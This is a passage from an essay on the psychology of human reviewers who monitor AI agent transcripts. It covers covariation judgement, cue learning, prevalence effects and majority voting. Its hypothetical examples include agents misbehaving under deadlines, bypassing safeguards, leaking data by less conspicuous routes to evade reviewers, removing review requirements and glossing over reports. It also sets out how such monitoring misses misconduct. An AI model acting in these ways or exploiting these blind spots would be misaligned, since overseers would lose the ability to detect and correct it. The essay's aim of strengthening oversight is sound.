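Other studies found a milder bias, in which people use the other cells but give them less weight. Mata reports that when people were asked directly how much each cell matters, they ranked A first, then B, C and D. Shaklee and Tucker (1980) found that the most common strategy was to compare confirming cases (A and D) with disconfirming ones (B and C). This strategy uses all four cells but still goes wrong when the totals are lopsided. In the deadline example, there are 300 confirming cases and 100 disconfirming ones. If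 deadlines made no difference and the agent misbehaved in exactly 3% of both groups, there would be 294 and 106. Someone using this strategy would conclude in both cases that deadlines matter a great deal.

The experimenters' instructions may partly explain these results. Stone (1989), in *Subject sensitivity to changes in task and stimulus characteristics*, recounts an objection by the psychologist Ruth Beyth-Marom, who reread the instructions from several of these studies. Smedslund's wording directed the nurses towards how often symptom and disease occurred together, so they may have answered that question. This weakens the case that people cannot use all four cells. The same problem arises in transcript review, where reviewers are typically told to look for misbehaviour, which also directs their attention to the cases where something is present.

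McKenzie and Mikkelsen (2007), in *A Bayesian view of covariation assessment*, go further and argue that giving joint presence the most weight is rational. In their view, people are trying to work out whether a relationship exists in the wider world, where most features are absent most of the time, rather than summarising a table. The value of an observation is then its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if there is a relationship than if there is none. Suppose two features each occur in 10% of cases, and the alternatives are a correlation of 0.5 and no correlation. A case with both features has a likelihood ratio of 5.5, which is strong evidence for a relationship, while a case with neither has a ratio of 1.06, which is almost no evidence. Their experiments also confirmed the account's prediction that people treat joint absence as more informative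 when they know that absence is the rare state.

The example assumes a moderately strong correlation, but the same calculation works for deadlines and misbehaviour. Here, one hypothesis is that the agent misbehaves in 6% of sessions with a deadline and 2% of those without. The other is that it misbehaves in 3% of both.

| Kind of session | Number | Likelihood ratio of one session | All of them multiplied together |
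|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline, misbehaved | 6 | 2.00 | 64 |
| Deadline, behaved | 94 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| No deadline, misbehaved | 6 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| No deadline, behaved | 294 | 1.01 | 20 |

Together the 400 sessions favour a link by about 6 to 1, though this overstates the evidence because the first hypothesis was chosen to fit the data. The table largely supports McKenzie and Mikkelsen. The two groups of good sessions nearly cancel out, and the twelve bad ones supply almost all the evidence (64 × 0.088 = 5.6), so a reader is right to concentrate on the bad transcripts.

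But the reader can only interpret those twelve by knowing how common deadlines are. If a quarter of all sessions mention one, about three of the twelve bad sessions should do so by chance, so six is twice the expected number. A reader who thought half of all sessions mention a deadline would expect six and learn nothing. McKenzie and Mikkelsen claim only that people take rarity into account in roughly the right way, and explicitly not that they are ideal statisticians. At a correlation of 0.1, the conclusion depends on whether the reader thinks 25% or 50% of sessions mention a deadline, so a rough sense of rarity is unlikely to be good enough.

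### Seeing what one expects

People usually read transcripts with some idea of what they will find. In the late 1960s, the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman studied how such expectations affect someone reading many records. They wanted to know why clinicians kept trusting psychological test signs that research had found to be worthless. Davies describes one of their designs, in which students looked at drawings from the Draw-a-Person test, each labelled with a characteristic of the person who had supposedly drawn it. The Chapmans had matched labels to drawings so that the expected signs had no correlation with the characteristics. The students still reported that suspicious people drew big eyes, as many clinicians believed. The Chapmans called this an illusory correlation.

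They obtained a similar result with responses to Rorschach inkblots. The students also failed to find the responses that really did go with a diagnosis, but not in a way that anyone would guess. This second finding matters more for oversight, because a reviewer with the same weakness would miss warning signs that nobody has thought of, while confirming those that everybody already believes in.

Billman, Bornstein and Richards (1992), in *Effects of Expectancy on Assessing Covariation in Data*, compared how different expectations affect people's judgements of correlation. They gave 48 students sets of 15 observations with correlations of 0.5, 0 or −0.5. Each set concerned a pair of things. People believed that some pairs were positively related, some negatively related and some unrelated, and had no opinion about the others. The students did best when they had no opinion. When they expected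 a relationship, they could still tell the sets apart, but their ratings leaned towards what they expected. When they were sure that the two things were unrelated, they could barely distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from one of zero or −0.5.

Those correlations are five times as strong as the one in the deadline example. Some features that sway AI hiring and lending decisions, such as the formality of a loan applicant's prose, might well seem irrelevant to a reviewer. If reviewers are like these students, they could overlook even a strong effect of such a feature.

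A theory is not always harmful. Stone cites experiments by Jack Wright and Gregory Murphy in which people judged correlations better and more consistently when a cover story gave them a theory about the numbers, even a mistaken one. To reconcile this with their own results, Billman and colleagues suggest that meaningful material is easier to remember and compare than bare numbers, whatever one believes about it, and that earlier studies had not separated this benefit from the effect of the belief. Transcripts are already meaningful, so a reviewer would get this benefit without a theory.

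Expectations also change what people remember. Davies recounts a reanalysis of ratings from a summer camp, where counsellors scored children's behaviour every day and then again from memory at the end of the summer. Traits that sound alike correlated much more strongly in the final ratings than in the daily ones. A reviewer who reads transcripts for a month and then writes down general impressions risks the same error. Noting each case at the time should help, but does not remove the bias entirely. In *Correlational bias in observer ratings*, 50 people rated fictitious persons on pairs of traits, and their assumptions about which traits go together systematically affected the correlations in their ratings. If the same reviewer scores each transcript for both "time pressure" and "cutting corners", part of any correlation between the scores may come from the reviewer's own assumptions.

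### When two rare things coincide

Reviewers with no prior theory can also see a relationship where there is none, because both features are uncommon. In 1976 David Hamilton and Robert Gifford showed students statements about members of two groups, such as that a member of Group A had visited a sick friend in hospital. Group A appeared twice as often as Group B, but 31% of each group's acts were undesirable. The students' estimates, reported in Bott (2020), *New Insights Into Cognitive Processes in Pseudocontingency Inference*, work out at 34% for Group A and 44% for Group B.

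Hamilton and Gifford explained this through attention. In their account, rare groups and rare kinds of act both stand out, so when the two coincide people notice the combination, process it more deeply and recall it more easily, which leads them to overestimate how often it occurred. Early studies seemed to support this, because people recalled more of the bad acts by Group B than of any other kind of statement. But someone who already thinks badly of Group B will tend to guess "Group B" when unsure who did something bad, and this looks the same as good memory. Later researchers used recognition tests and statistical models that separate remembering from guessing, and Bott reports that they found people remembered bad acts no better when Group B had committed them. The overestimate is well established, but better memory for the doubly rare cases probably does not cause it.

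Bott favours pseudocontingencies as the explanation. A pseudocontingency is a relationship that people infer from how common each feature is on its own, without using how often the two occur together. If most statements concern Group A and most acts are good, people link Group A with good acts, and therefore the less common group with bad acts. In one of Bott's illustrative tables, 12 of 36 cases have one rare feature, another 12 have the other, and none have both, so the true correlation is −0.5. Experiments with tables like this have found that people can still infer a positive relationship. The tendency is stronger in people with less working-memory capacity, and when the totals for each feature stand out more than the combinations.

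In the deadline example, most sessions have no deadline, and in most of them the agent behaves well. A reviewer who reasoned in this way would correctly link deadlines with misbehaviour, but only by luck. The reviewer would have reached the same conclusion if the agent had misbehaved at equal rates, in 3 of the 100 sessions with deadlines and 9 of the 300 without. A newly released model that accounts for a small share of sessions could get a bad reputation for the same reason.

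Totals for separate teams can mislead in a similar way. Suppose one team has 200 sessions, of which 150 mention deadlines and 20 contain misbehaviour, while another has 200, of which 50 mention deadlines and 4 contain misbehaviour. Deadlines might still make no difference within either team. The rate of misbehaviour could be 10% with and without a deadline in the first team (15 of 150 and 5 of 50) and 2% either way in the second (1 of 50 and 3 of 150). The teams' rates would then differ for some other reason, but someone who saw only the totals could easily conclude that deadlines lead to misbehaviour.

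Bott also found that pseudocontingencies misled people much less often when they searched for information themselves than when they observed cases someone else had selected. This is one of the more encouraging results for human review, and it supports letting reviewers choose which transcripts to open, although many work through a queue.

### Reading only the flagged transcripts

In a typical monitoring system, an AI judge chooses what goes into the queue, and people see only what it flags. Suppose the judge is perfect and passes on exactly the twelve bad transcripts, six of which mention a deadline. Those twelve are compatible with any of the following:

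| Sessions with a deadline, out of 400 | Misbehaviour with a deadline | Misbehaviour without | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6% | 2% | +0.04 |
| 200 | 3% | 3% | 0 |
| 300 | 2% | 6% | −0.04 |

The reviewers have only the left-hand column of the two-by-two table, cells A and C. They cannot tell which row they are in, however skilfully or carefully they read, so this failure has nothing to do with the psychology of judgement. The psychology does suggest that they may not notice the other two cells are missing, since people tend to see the cases where both features are present as the most important.

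An imperfect judge also passes on some good transcripts, and these can mislead reviewers further. Suppose the judge catches all twelve bad sessions but treats talk of time pressure as suspicious in itself, so it wrongly flags 20% of the good sessions with deadlines and 5% of the other good ones. The reviewers receive 25 transcripts that mention a deadline and 21 that do not, with 6 bad ones in each group. The rate of misbehaviour in their queue is therefore 24% with a deadline and 29% without. A reviewer who classified every transcript correctly and calculated ΔP without error would conclude that the agent behaves slightly better under deadlines, when it actually misbehaves three times as often.

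The reviewers can get the missing information fairly easily. They only need to know how many of the 400 sessions mention a deadline, so they don't have to read the 388 good transcripts. A word search could give a rough count. For a feature that no word search would find, such as an impatient user, they could read 100 transcripts drawn at random from the whole collection. If the true share were 25%, their estimate would be within about 8 percentage points of it. But they would first have to suspect that the feature matters, and they have little reason to when exactly half of the bad cases in their queue mention a deadline.

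## Learning from experience which cues matter

People can learn to use a relationship they cannot put a number on, as the students did when they predicted work efficiency from commuting distance. Similarly, a reviewer might not know how much more often agents misbehave under a deadline, but still get better over hundreds of transcripts at sensing which sessions need a closer look. The third premise of the argument against unaided reading is that reviewers do not improve in this way, because review work does not teach them which cues matter.

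Psychologists have studied this kind of learning since the 1950s. In a typical experiment, a person sees a few cues, predicts an outcome and then finds out the right answer, often for a hundred trials or more. The cues are only loosely related to the outcome, so nobody can be right every time. *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) lists 315 publications.

### A reviewer in the lens model

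Much of this research uses the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to describe perception and Kenneth Hammond later extended to expert judgement. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) explains that people often cannot observe what they are judging and have to infer it from imperfect cues, as if looking at it through a lens.

For a reviewer, the hidden truth is how seriously the agent misbehaved, as a full investigation would establish it. (Psychologists call this truth the "criterion", which is unrelated to the threshold of that name in signal detection theory.) The cues are features of the transcript, and the judgement is the reviewer's rating of how suspicious the session looks. Each cue has a validity, and the reviewer may rely on it too much or too little. Achievement is the correlation between the ratings and the truth over many transcripts.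 In an early application in 1955, Hammond had ten clinical psychologists estimate the IQs of 78 patients from four features of the patients' Rorschach responses. The psychologists' median achievement was 0.47.

The lens model equation, as Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give it, breaks achievement down into its sources:

rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

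- rₐ is achievement.
- Rₑ is predictability, or how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth.
- Rₛ is consistency, or how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the reviewer's own ratings. It falls if the reviewer rates similar transcripts differently.
- G is matching, the correlation between those two weighted sums. It equals 1 when the reviewer gives the cues the right relative weights.
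- C is the correlation between the parts of the truth and of the ratings that the weighted sums leave unexplained. It is positive if, for example, the reviewer picks up a real sign that is not on the list of cues.

Suppose there are two uncorrelated cues. The number of safeguards the agent bypassed correlates 0.4 with the truth, and the number of times the user had to repeat a request correlates 0.3. Predictability is √(0.4² + 0.3²), or 0.5. The reviewer uses only the bypassed safeguards, and the ratings correlate 0.8 with that cue, so consistency is 0.8. Matching is 0.4/0.5, which is also 0.8. If C is zero, achievement is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32.

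Either learning to give the second cue its proper weight or applying the first cue with perfect consistency would raise this reviewer's achievement to 0.40. Doing both would raise it to 0.5, the most anyone could achieve with a weighted sum of these cues. The equation does not describe how the reviewer thinks. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, a recent paper on how people combine cues, makes this point about the whole approach, whose regression models capture how accurate people are but only indirectly how they reach their judgments.

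### How well people learn

Karelaia and Hogarth pooled 259 tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 individual judgements. Achievement averaged 0.55, predictability 0.79, matching 0.81, consistency 0.80 and C 0.05. Where people could practise, their achievement rose from 0.41 by an average of 0.18 over about 100 trials. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks from 86 papers and also finds fairly high average achievement.

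People can learn from experience which cues matter, sometimes very well. In a 1965 experiment that Holzworth summarises, 57 people used three cues to make 200 predictions, and their achievement reached about 0.73, when the best possible was 0.83. They had the cues in the right order of importance within 40 trials. In 1988 Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower showed that students could learn to diagnose fictitious diseases from four symptoms, none of which was conclusive. In 1994 Barbara Knowlton and colleagues used a similar exercise, the weather prediction task, in which people forecast rain or sunshine from cards that are only probabilistically related to the outcome. Patients with amnesia improved about as much as healthy people over the first 50 trials, so early learning of this kind does not seem to require a good memory for individual cases.

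It is less clear that people can learn cues as weak as those in transcripts. Karelaia and Hogarth found that neither matching nor consistency depended on predictability, which suggests that people cope as well with noisy tasks as with predictable ones. But most of these tasks were not very noisy. Predictability had a standard deviation of 0.19 across tasks, so a task at 0.4 was about two standard deviations below the average. In the earlier example, the correlation between deadlines and misbehaviour was only 0.1.

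A 1982 experiment by Håkan Alm and Berndt Brehmer is more discouraging. Their 48 students behaved much the same with a cue of validity 0.4 as with one unrelated to the outcome. Alm and Brehmer suggested that people may not learn weak cues at all, but may assume from the start that more of one thing goes with more of another, which looks like learning when the assumption happens to be right. Malmi's students, who predicted as if unrelated numbers were related, seem to have made the same assumption.

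Additional cues also make learning harder. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, average matching was 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more. In an experiment with 595 students that Holzworth describes, irrelevant cues lowered performance. The effect shrank with practice but had not disappeared after 400 trials, and it was largest when the useful cue was only moderately valid. A reviewer might consider dozens of features in a transcript, most of which probably have no bearing on misconduct.

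A cue can also have a non-linear relationship with the outcome. Very short and very long final reports might both be warning signs, while reports of ordinary length are not. Brehmer found in 1987 that 32 students learned linear tasks quickly and non-linear ones not at all. Participants in other experiments did better, and in one they eventually learned non-linear rules, though much later than linear ones. A reviewer who expects reports to get steadily better or worse with length may therefore take a long time to notice that both extremes are warning signs.

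Professional experience does not seem to solve these problems. After allowing for differences between tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts used cues more consistently than novices but were no better at giving each cue its correct weight. Only 27 of the tasks in their analysis involved experts, though. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that earlier meta-analyses did not properly correct for measurement error and other artefacts, which could distort comparisons between kinds of task.

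### Why knowing the right answer may not help

In 1973 Hammond, David Summers and Donald Deane compared outcome feedback, which means telling people the right answer after each judgement, with information about how the task worked. Their 30 students received one, the other or both. According to Holzworth, outcome feedback was unnecessary for improvement and even hindered it.

The deadline example suggests why. A reviewer is right to be more suspicious of sessions with a deadline, but 94 out of 100 such sessions will turn out to be innocent, and each time the suspicion will look like a mistake. A reviewer who changes policy after every apparent mistake will become less consistent, even if the original policy was right. Hammond and Summers argued in 1972 that poor performance often comes from this lack of control rather than a lack of knowledge.

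People find it hard to accept that part of the outcome is random. When Jan Kuylenstierna and Brehmer gave students memory aids and told them the task was statistical, the students improved somewhat but still tried complicated rules to explain chance fluctuations. In a 1977 dissertation by H. R. Howson, people who had learned the task from full instructions became less accurate when they began receiving feedback containing random variation, yet believed they were improving.

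In the 1980 article *In one word: Not from experience*, Brehmer argued that research had not shown that experience improves judgement, because people look for confirming evidence, disregard negative information and assume causes where there is only probability. The average gain of 0.18 in Karelaia and Hogarth's data counts against the strongest form of this claim, though they found no evidence that outcome feedback was responsible for the gain.

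Joshua Klayman objected that experimenters usually tell people what the cues are and test whether they learn the weights, whereas in ordinary life people first have to discover the cues. In experiments he published in 1988, 36 students learned to predict the behaviour of a computer display that depended on four to six cues, several of which nobody had pointed out to them. Holzworth reports that the students used outcome feedback to discover the hidden cues, and did so more effectively when they could design their own experiments. This is probably the best evidence against the third premise, since a reviewer looking for an unknown pattern also has to discover cues. But Klayman's students saw the outcome every time, and some could change the conditions and watch what happened, which someone reading an archive of old transcripts can't do.

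### When an obvious sign crowds out a faint one

Cues can also compete, so that people who already rely on a strong cue fail to learn a weaker one. A standard model of learning, the Rescorla–Wagner rule, explains this by supposing that people learn only when something surprises them. After each case, the weight of every cue that was present changes by

learning rate × (outcome − sum of the weights of the cues present)

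Suppose an agent that leaks data sometimes contacts an unknown server, which is an obvious sign, and sometimes writes an unusually vague report, which is a faint one. Let the outcome be 1 for a leak and the learning rate be 0.1. If a reviewer with no experience sees a leak accompanied only by a vague report, the weight they give to vague reports rises by 0.1 × (1 − 0), or 0.1. If the reviewer has already learned to give the server a weight of 0.9 and both signs accompany the leak, the weight of the vague report rises by only 0.1 × (1 − 0.9), or 0.01, because the reviewer already expected a leak. Gluck and Bower used a rule of this type to model how their students learned.

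Several of the experiments that Holzworth summarises show similar effects. In 1987 Stephen Edgell and J. M. Morrissey studied 446 students in tasks where a second source of information became useful only after training had begun. The students used it less than they would have if it had been useful from the start. When medical students in a 1984 study of diagnosis were told only whether they were right, they partly corrected the weights they gave to the most important symptoms but hardly changed the weights they gave to other symptoms.

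In 1973, Brehmer had 96 students learn two single-cue tasks at the same time and found that the weaker cue interfered more with learning the stronger one than the other way round. While an obvious sign can stop a reviewer from learning a faint one, a collection of faint signs can also make the reviewer less reliable about the obvious one.

Ignoring the vague reports does no harm as long as every leak also involves an unknown server. But if an agent leaks data by a less conspicuous route, perhaps because its developer has trained it not to contact unknown servers, a reviewer who has caught dozens of leaks may be no better than a beginner at spotting it. If the rule applies to reviewers, training them partly on bad transcripts without the obvious sign should help, because only the faint sign could then explain the outcome.

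### What practice review work provides

In the experiments where people learned well, they usually found out the right answer immediately after each of a hundred or more judgements. Transcript reviewers seldom get such feedback. If a reviewer passes a bad transcript, normally nobody investigates it, so the reviewer never learns of the mistake. If the reviewer flags it, the answer may come weeks later, after the reviewer has forgotten the details.

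Reviewers learn even more slowly when bad transcripts are rare. If 1% of transcripts are bad, a reviewer would have to read about 10,000 to see 100 bad ones, which would take more than three years of full-time work. Training on a higher share of bad transcripts would shorten this, but it would also change how common reviewers expect bad transcripts to be.

The feedback itself may also be wrong. Terry Connolly and V. Miklausich found in 1973 that errors in feedback lowered performance, mainly by making people less consistent. Feedback that depends on the reviewer's own judgement is even worse. If an investigator tends to confirm whatever a reviewer has flagged, the reviewer's favourite cue will appear to work even if it doesn't. Holzworth reports that Colin Camerer, in a 1981 dissertation, gave people outcomes that depended on their own judgements and not on the cues, and they became overconfident.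 Mats Björkman and R. Nilsson used a similar arrangement in 1982 to produce false beliefs in a cue.

Reviewers also tend to read transcripts that someone has selected because they look bad. A 1987 dissertation by J. Kamouri suggests that this is a poor way to learn. People studied records of what managers had done and how many orders their customers then placed. Those who observed the records in a fixed sequence learned to predict orders best. Those who retrieved records by what the managers had done did less well, and those who retrieved them by the number of orders did worst. Bott and Klayman both found that people benefited from choosing what to look at, so the effect of choosing may depend on what the choice is based on. Picking sessions that differ in one circumstance, such as whether there was a deadline, resembles an experiment, unlike picking them by how badly they ended.

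Finally, what a reviewer has learned can become outdated when a developer releases a new version of a model. In a 1965 experiment, 29 nurses worked with three cues whose weights were two-thirds, one-third and zero. They ranked the cues correctly within the first 20 trials. After 100 trials the experimenters reversed the weights, and the nurses took about 60 trials to learn the new order, even with strong cues and the correct answer after every trial. People may get better at adapting to such changes. In another experiment, the validities of the cues changed on each of five days, and people adapted faster as the days went by.

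Review work has some advantages over laboratory tasks for learning which cues matter. Karelaia and Hogarth found that practice was associated with much better performance where cues overlapped, and with no improvement where they were independent. Signs of misbehaviour in transcripts probably do overlap, since an agent that bypasses one safeguard may well bypass another and gloss over both. Some evidence also suggests that people learn more when they have to work out the cues for themselves, as reviewers do, than when they are given them as numbers. The third premise is therefore plausible mainly because reviewers so rarely find out whether an agent misbehaved, rather than because people cannot learn. The premise would be less true in an organisation that investigated a random sample of transcripts, including ones that nobody had flagged, and promptly told its reviewers the results.

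### Telling people how the cues relate to the outcome

The remedy with the best record is to tell people how each cue relates to the outcome, which psychologists call task information. Frederick Todd and Hammond tested it in 1965 with 72 students, who estimated a number from the size of a circle and the positions of a line and a pointer on it. Students who could compare how much they relied on each cue with how well it actually predicted the number did better than students who saw only the right answers. Seeing the right answers as well as the comparison did not help further. In later studies of medical diagnosis, which Holzworth also summarises, students learned to recognise urinary tract infections more accurately when a computer compared the weight they gave each cue with the correct weight.

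The psychologists Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor, who reviewed this research in 1989, concluded that people learn more from information about the task than from information about their own judgements. Karelaia and Hogarth's averages point the same way:

| Type of feedback | Achievement before practice | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Right answers | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| How the person uses the cues | 0.34 | 0.21 |
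| How the cues relate to the outcome | 0.23 | 0.29 |

These gains are not directly comparable, because people who start lower have more room to improve. After adjusting for this, Karelaia and Hogarth found that task information was the only type of feedback that helped. It raised the product of matching and consistency by roughly 0.1 but had no statistically significant effect on achievement, so the evidence for it is good but not overwhelming.

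The evidence is weaker for tasks in which people choose between two answers, as reviewers do when they decide whether to flag a transcript. In *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, Castellan (1972) had 972 students predict over 300 trials whether an arrow would point left or right. The cues were a shape (square or triangle) and the direction of the bars that made it up. All the students saw the right answer each time, and some also received regular messages about how much weight each cue deserved, but none of the messages improved their accuracy.

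The messages gave the students a weight between zero and one for how useful the shape was, but not whether a square meant left or right, which may have been what they most needed to know. In *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning*, Weston, Newell and colleagues (2009) found in three experiments that feedback can help in such tasks if it enables people to work out which way a cue points. A reviewer would therefore probably learn little from being told that deadlines have a validity of 0.1. It would be more useful to hear that the agent misbehaves in 6% of sessions with a deadline and 2% of those without.

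Two experiments by Janet Sniezek support giving people rates of this kind. In the first, run with A. P. Reeves in 1986, people made 150 predictions from a single cue. They did much better when they could also see the average past outcome for the cue's current value. In the second, two years later, averages again made predictions more accurate and consistent, while seeing one randomly chosen past case made them less so. Holzworth notes that the single case led people to weight the cues more appropriately, so examples may still be useful in training. But a reviewer judging a transcript is probably better off seeing the rate for similar sessions than a description of one of them.

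Reviewers may not use the information even if they have it. In 1986 Hal Arkes, Robyn Dawes and Caryn Christensen gave people a simple rule that was right 70% of the time. People who knew the subject well, or thought they did, used the rule less than others and did worse as a result. Asking reviewers for reasons might help. Roger Hagafors and Brehmer found in 1983 that people who had to justify their judgements were more consistent, specifically when the task was unpredictable and they received no feedback. Most transcript review meets both conditions.

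Before reviewers can be given task information, such as the rates with and without a deadline, someone must also think to look at deadlines, label enough transcripts to measure both rates, and check that the difference still holds for the current model.

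## Searching for something that is seldom there

Telling reviewers how often an agent misbehaves may help them weigh the evidence, but it also tells them that almost no transcripts contain misbehaviour. The fourth premise of the argument against unaided reading is that expecting misbehaviour to be rare makes people miss cases they would otherwise recognise.

The best-known evidence dates from 2005, when the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search pictures of imitation luggage for a target. People missed about 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

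Training does not remove this prevalence effect. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a later test in which airport screeners examined five sets of bags. Banned objects were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners found them more reliably in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth.

The rarity of each kind of target seems to matter too. In a game about airport security, players searched for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 27% of these, compared with 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, though they may also have known the rarest items less well. An agent that misbehaves in 2% of sessions might do so in twenty different ways, each as rare as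 the items that players usually missed.

The effect also appears with moving scenes. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed drivers dashboard clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road. Hazards appeared in 220 of 440 clips in one session and 20 of 500 in another. The drivers missed hazards at more than twice the rate in the session with fewer hazards. In a further experiment the effect grew as prevalence fell to 1%, and explaining the effect to people beforehand did not prevent it.

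### A stricter criterion and a shorter search

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that when targets become rare, people may adopt a stricter criterion or give up sooner when they have found nothing. Across the many visual search experiments, the criterion changes consistently, while sensitivity changes little.

People also search for less time when targets are rare. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) had 106 people look for a letter T among Ls and told them after each display whether they were right. When 20% of the displays contained a T instead of 80%, people missed a larger share of the Ts and spent less time on the displays without one.

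Early stopping cannot explain all the misses. The road clips ended after a third of a second whatever the drivers did, yet misses still more than doubled. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that forcing people to respond more slowly did not help them find rare targets. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* also gives little weight to early stopping in searches through changing displays. The drivers were not simply pressing the "no hazard" key out of habit either, since the effect persisted when Kosovicheva and colleagues let them correct their answers.

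Early stopping probably matters more with transcripts, because a reviewer can close one at any point. Suppose the only incriminating passage is equally likely to be anywhere in a 10,000-word transcript. A reviewer who always stops after 6,000 words will miss the 40% of such passages that come later, however little evidence they need to flag one. An organisation could distinguish early stopping from other causes of misses by logging what reviewers had on screen. A reviewer who never reached the passage stopped too early, while one who reached it but didn't flag it had a strict criterion or low sensitivity.

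A stricter criterion may even be a sensible response to rarity. In signal detection theory, the criterion that keeps the total cost of errors lowest is

c = ln[((1 − b)/b) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d′

where b is the base rate. Take a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who treats both errors as equally costly. At a base rate of 50%, the best criterion is 0 and the reviewer misses 16% of bad transcripts. At 1%, it is ln(99)/2, or 2.3, and the reviewer misses 90%. This reviewer makes fewer mistakes in total than a more lenient one would, but is almost useless as a safeguard. To bring the best criterion back to 0 at a 1% base rate, a miss would have to cost the reviewer 99 times as much as a false alarm. Few workplaces reward people on anything like that scale, and a manager who complains about every false alarm pushes the criterion the other way.

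This problem differs from tiring during a long watch. In the classic vigilance experiments, people waited for brief signals and missed those that came while their attention was elsewhere. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screening image, by contrast, stays in view until the expert moves on. A transcript also stays in view. Rest breaks should help someone who watches an agent's actions live, but they would not change how much evidence a reviewer demands.

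### When people widen the definition instead

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In 2018 David Levari and colleagues showed people dots ranging from blue to purple and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rarer, people called more of the ambiguous ones blue. When threatening faces became rare, people judged more neutral faces to be threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones as unethical. The last task resembles transcript review more than searching luggage does, because it involves judging conduct from a written description.

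The difference may depend largely on feedback. In 2021 Wanyi Lyu and colleagues found that people widened their definition when they weren't told whether their answers were right, and narrowed it when they were. People who are repeatedly told that "not blue" is correct learn that blue is rare, while those who hear nothing may start to suspect that they are saying "not blue" too often.

Later experiments mostly fit this explanation. When Cox repeated the letter search without feedback, with 98 people, rarity had no reliable effect on misses but increased false alarms. The drivers in the road study showed the prevalence effect only when they received feedback after each clip. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked novices and medical professionals to pick out cancerous blood cells, called blasts. With feedback, both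 groups became stricter when blasts were rare, though the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group changed much. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found the prevalence effect with feedback and at most a weak reversal without it. Rarity seems to widen people's definitions most reliably when the category has no clear boundary.

People can learn that targets are rare without getting feedback. Lyu and colleagues note that radiologists in clinics show the prevalence effect without it, presumably because they already know how rare cancer is. Reviewers seldom learn whether they were right, but many will know that serious misbehaviour is rare. They may therefore miss blatant cases, such as an agent that removes a review requirement, while applying vague categories, such as overselling, more and more broadly.

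People may also become less accurate about the common cases. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 226 people classified 150 pictures of galaxies as smooth or not smooth, without feedback. An AI system had passed these pictures on to humans because it could not classify them reliably. People correctly classified 72% of the smooth galaxies when half of the galaxies were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were smooth. Their accuracy on the rarer, non-smooth galaxies did not fall. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expected a more even mixture and began to doubt a long run of identical answers. In a queue of mostly innocent transcripts, similar doubts would produce false alarms.

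A real improvement can be hidden if reviewers' definition of misbehaviour widens. Suppose a developer reduces an agent's misbehaviour from 10% of sessions to 2%. Before the change, the strict reviewer from the d′ example would flag about 13% of all transcripts. If that reviewer's criterion then drifts down from 0.5 to 0, the hit rate rises from 69% to 84% and the false-alarm rate from 7% to 16%. The reviewer now flags about 17% of transcripts, even though misbehaviour has fallen by four-fifths. Having the same people rate old and new transcripts in a shuffled order, without knowing which is which, would prevent this drift from hiding the improvement.

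### Why a majority vote can make things worse

If one reviewer misses too much, one remedy is to ask several and take the majority answer. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested whether this works when targets are rare. They started with data from earlier experiments in which students classified blood cells as blasts or not. The students got no feedback during the main task, but the experimenters told them before each block what share of the cells were blasts.

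When 10% of the images showed blasts, the average student missed 51.1% of them. Epping and colleagues then randomly drew seven students' answers for each image and took the majority verdict. The majority missed more blasts than the average student, and larger groups missed more than smaller ones.

A simple formula shows why. If three people each have a chance p of being right about a cell, independently of each other, the majority is right when all three are, which has probability p³, or when exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). The majority's chance of being right is therefore

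p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

This is larger than p when p is above one half and smaller when p is below it. If each person catches 80% of the blasts, the majority catches about 90%. At the students' 48.9%, the majority catches 48.3%. If each person catches 30%, the majority catches about 22%.

Voting did reduce misses when 25% of the cells were blasts, because most students caught most of the blasts at that rate. A majority vote among reviewers would therefore reduce misses if each reviewer usually catches the misbehaviour, but increase them if each usually lets it through. An organisation can tell which applies only by planting cases with known answers.

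An organisation need not require a majority, however. If three reviewers each catch 40% of bad transcripts and wrongly flag 3% of good ones, together they catch 35% of the bad transcripts when two must agree and 78% when one flag is enough, though the one-flag rule also wrongly flags 9% of the good transcripts. These figures assume that the reviewers err independently. If they all expect that nothing is wrong, they will tend to miss the same transcripts, and extra reviewers will add less.

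### Balanced feedback and recalibration

Epping and colleagues next ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images had known answers, and people received feedback and scores on those alone. The rest stood for the platform's real work, and 20% of them were always blasts. The experiment varied how many of the images with known answers were blasts, and whether people answered yes or no or gave a probability:

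| | 20% of feedback images were blasts | 50% of feedback images were blasts |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 75 people | 67 people |
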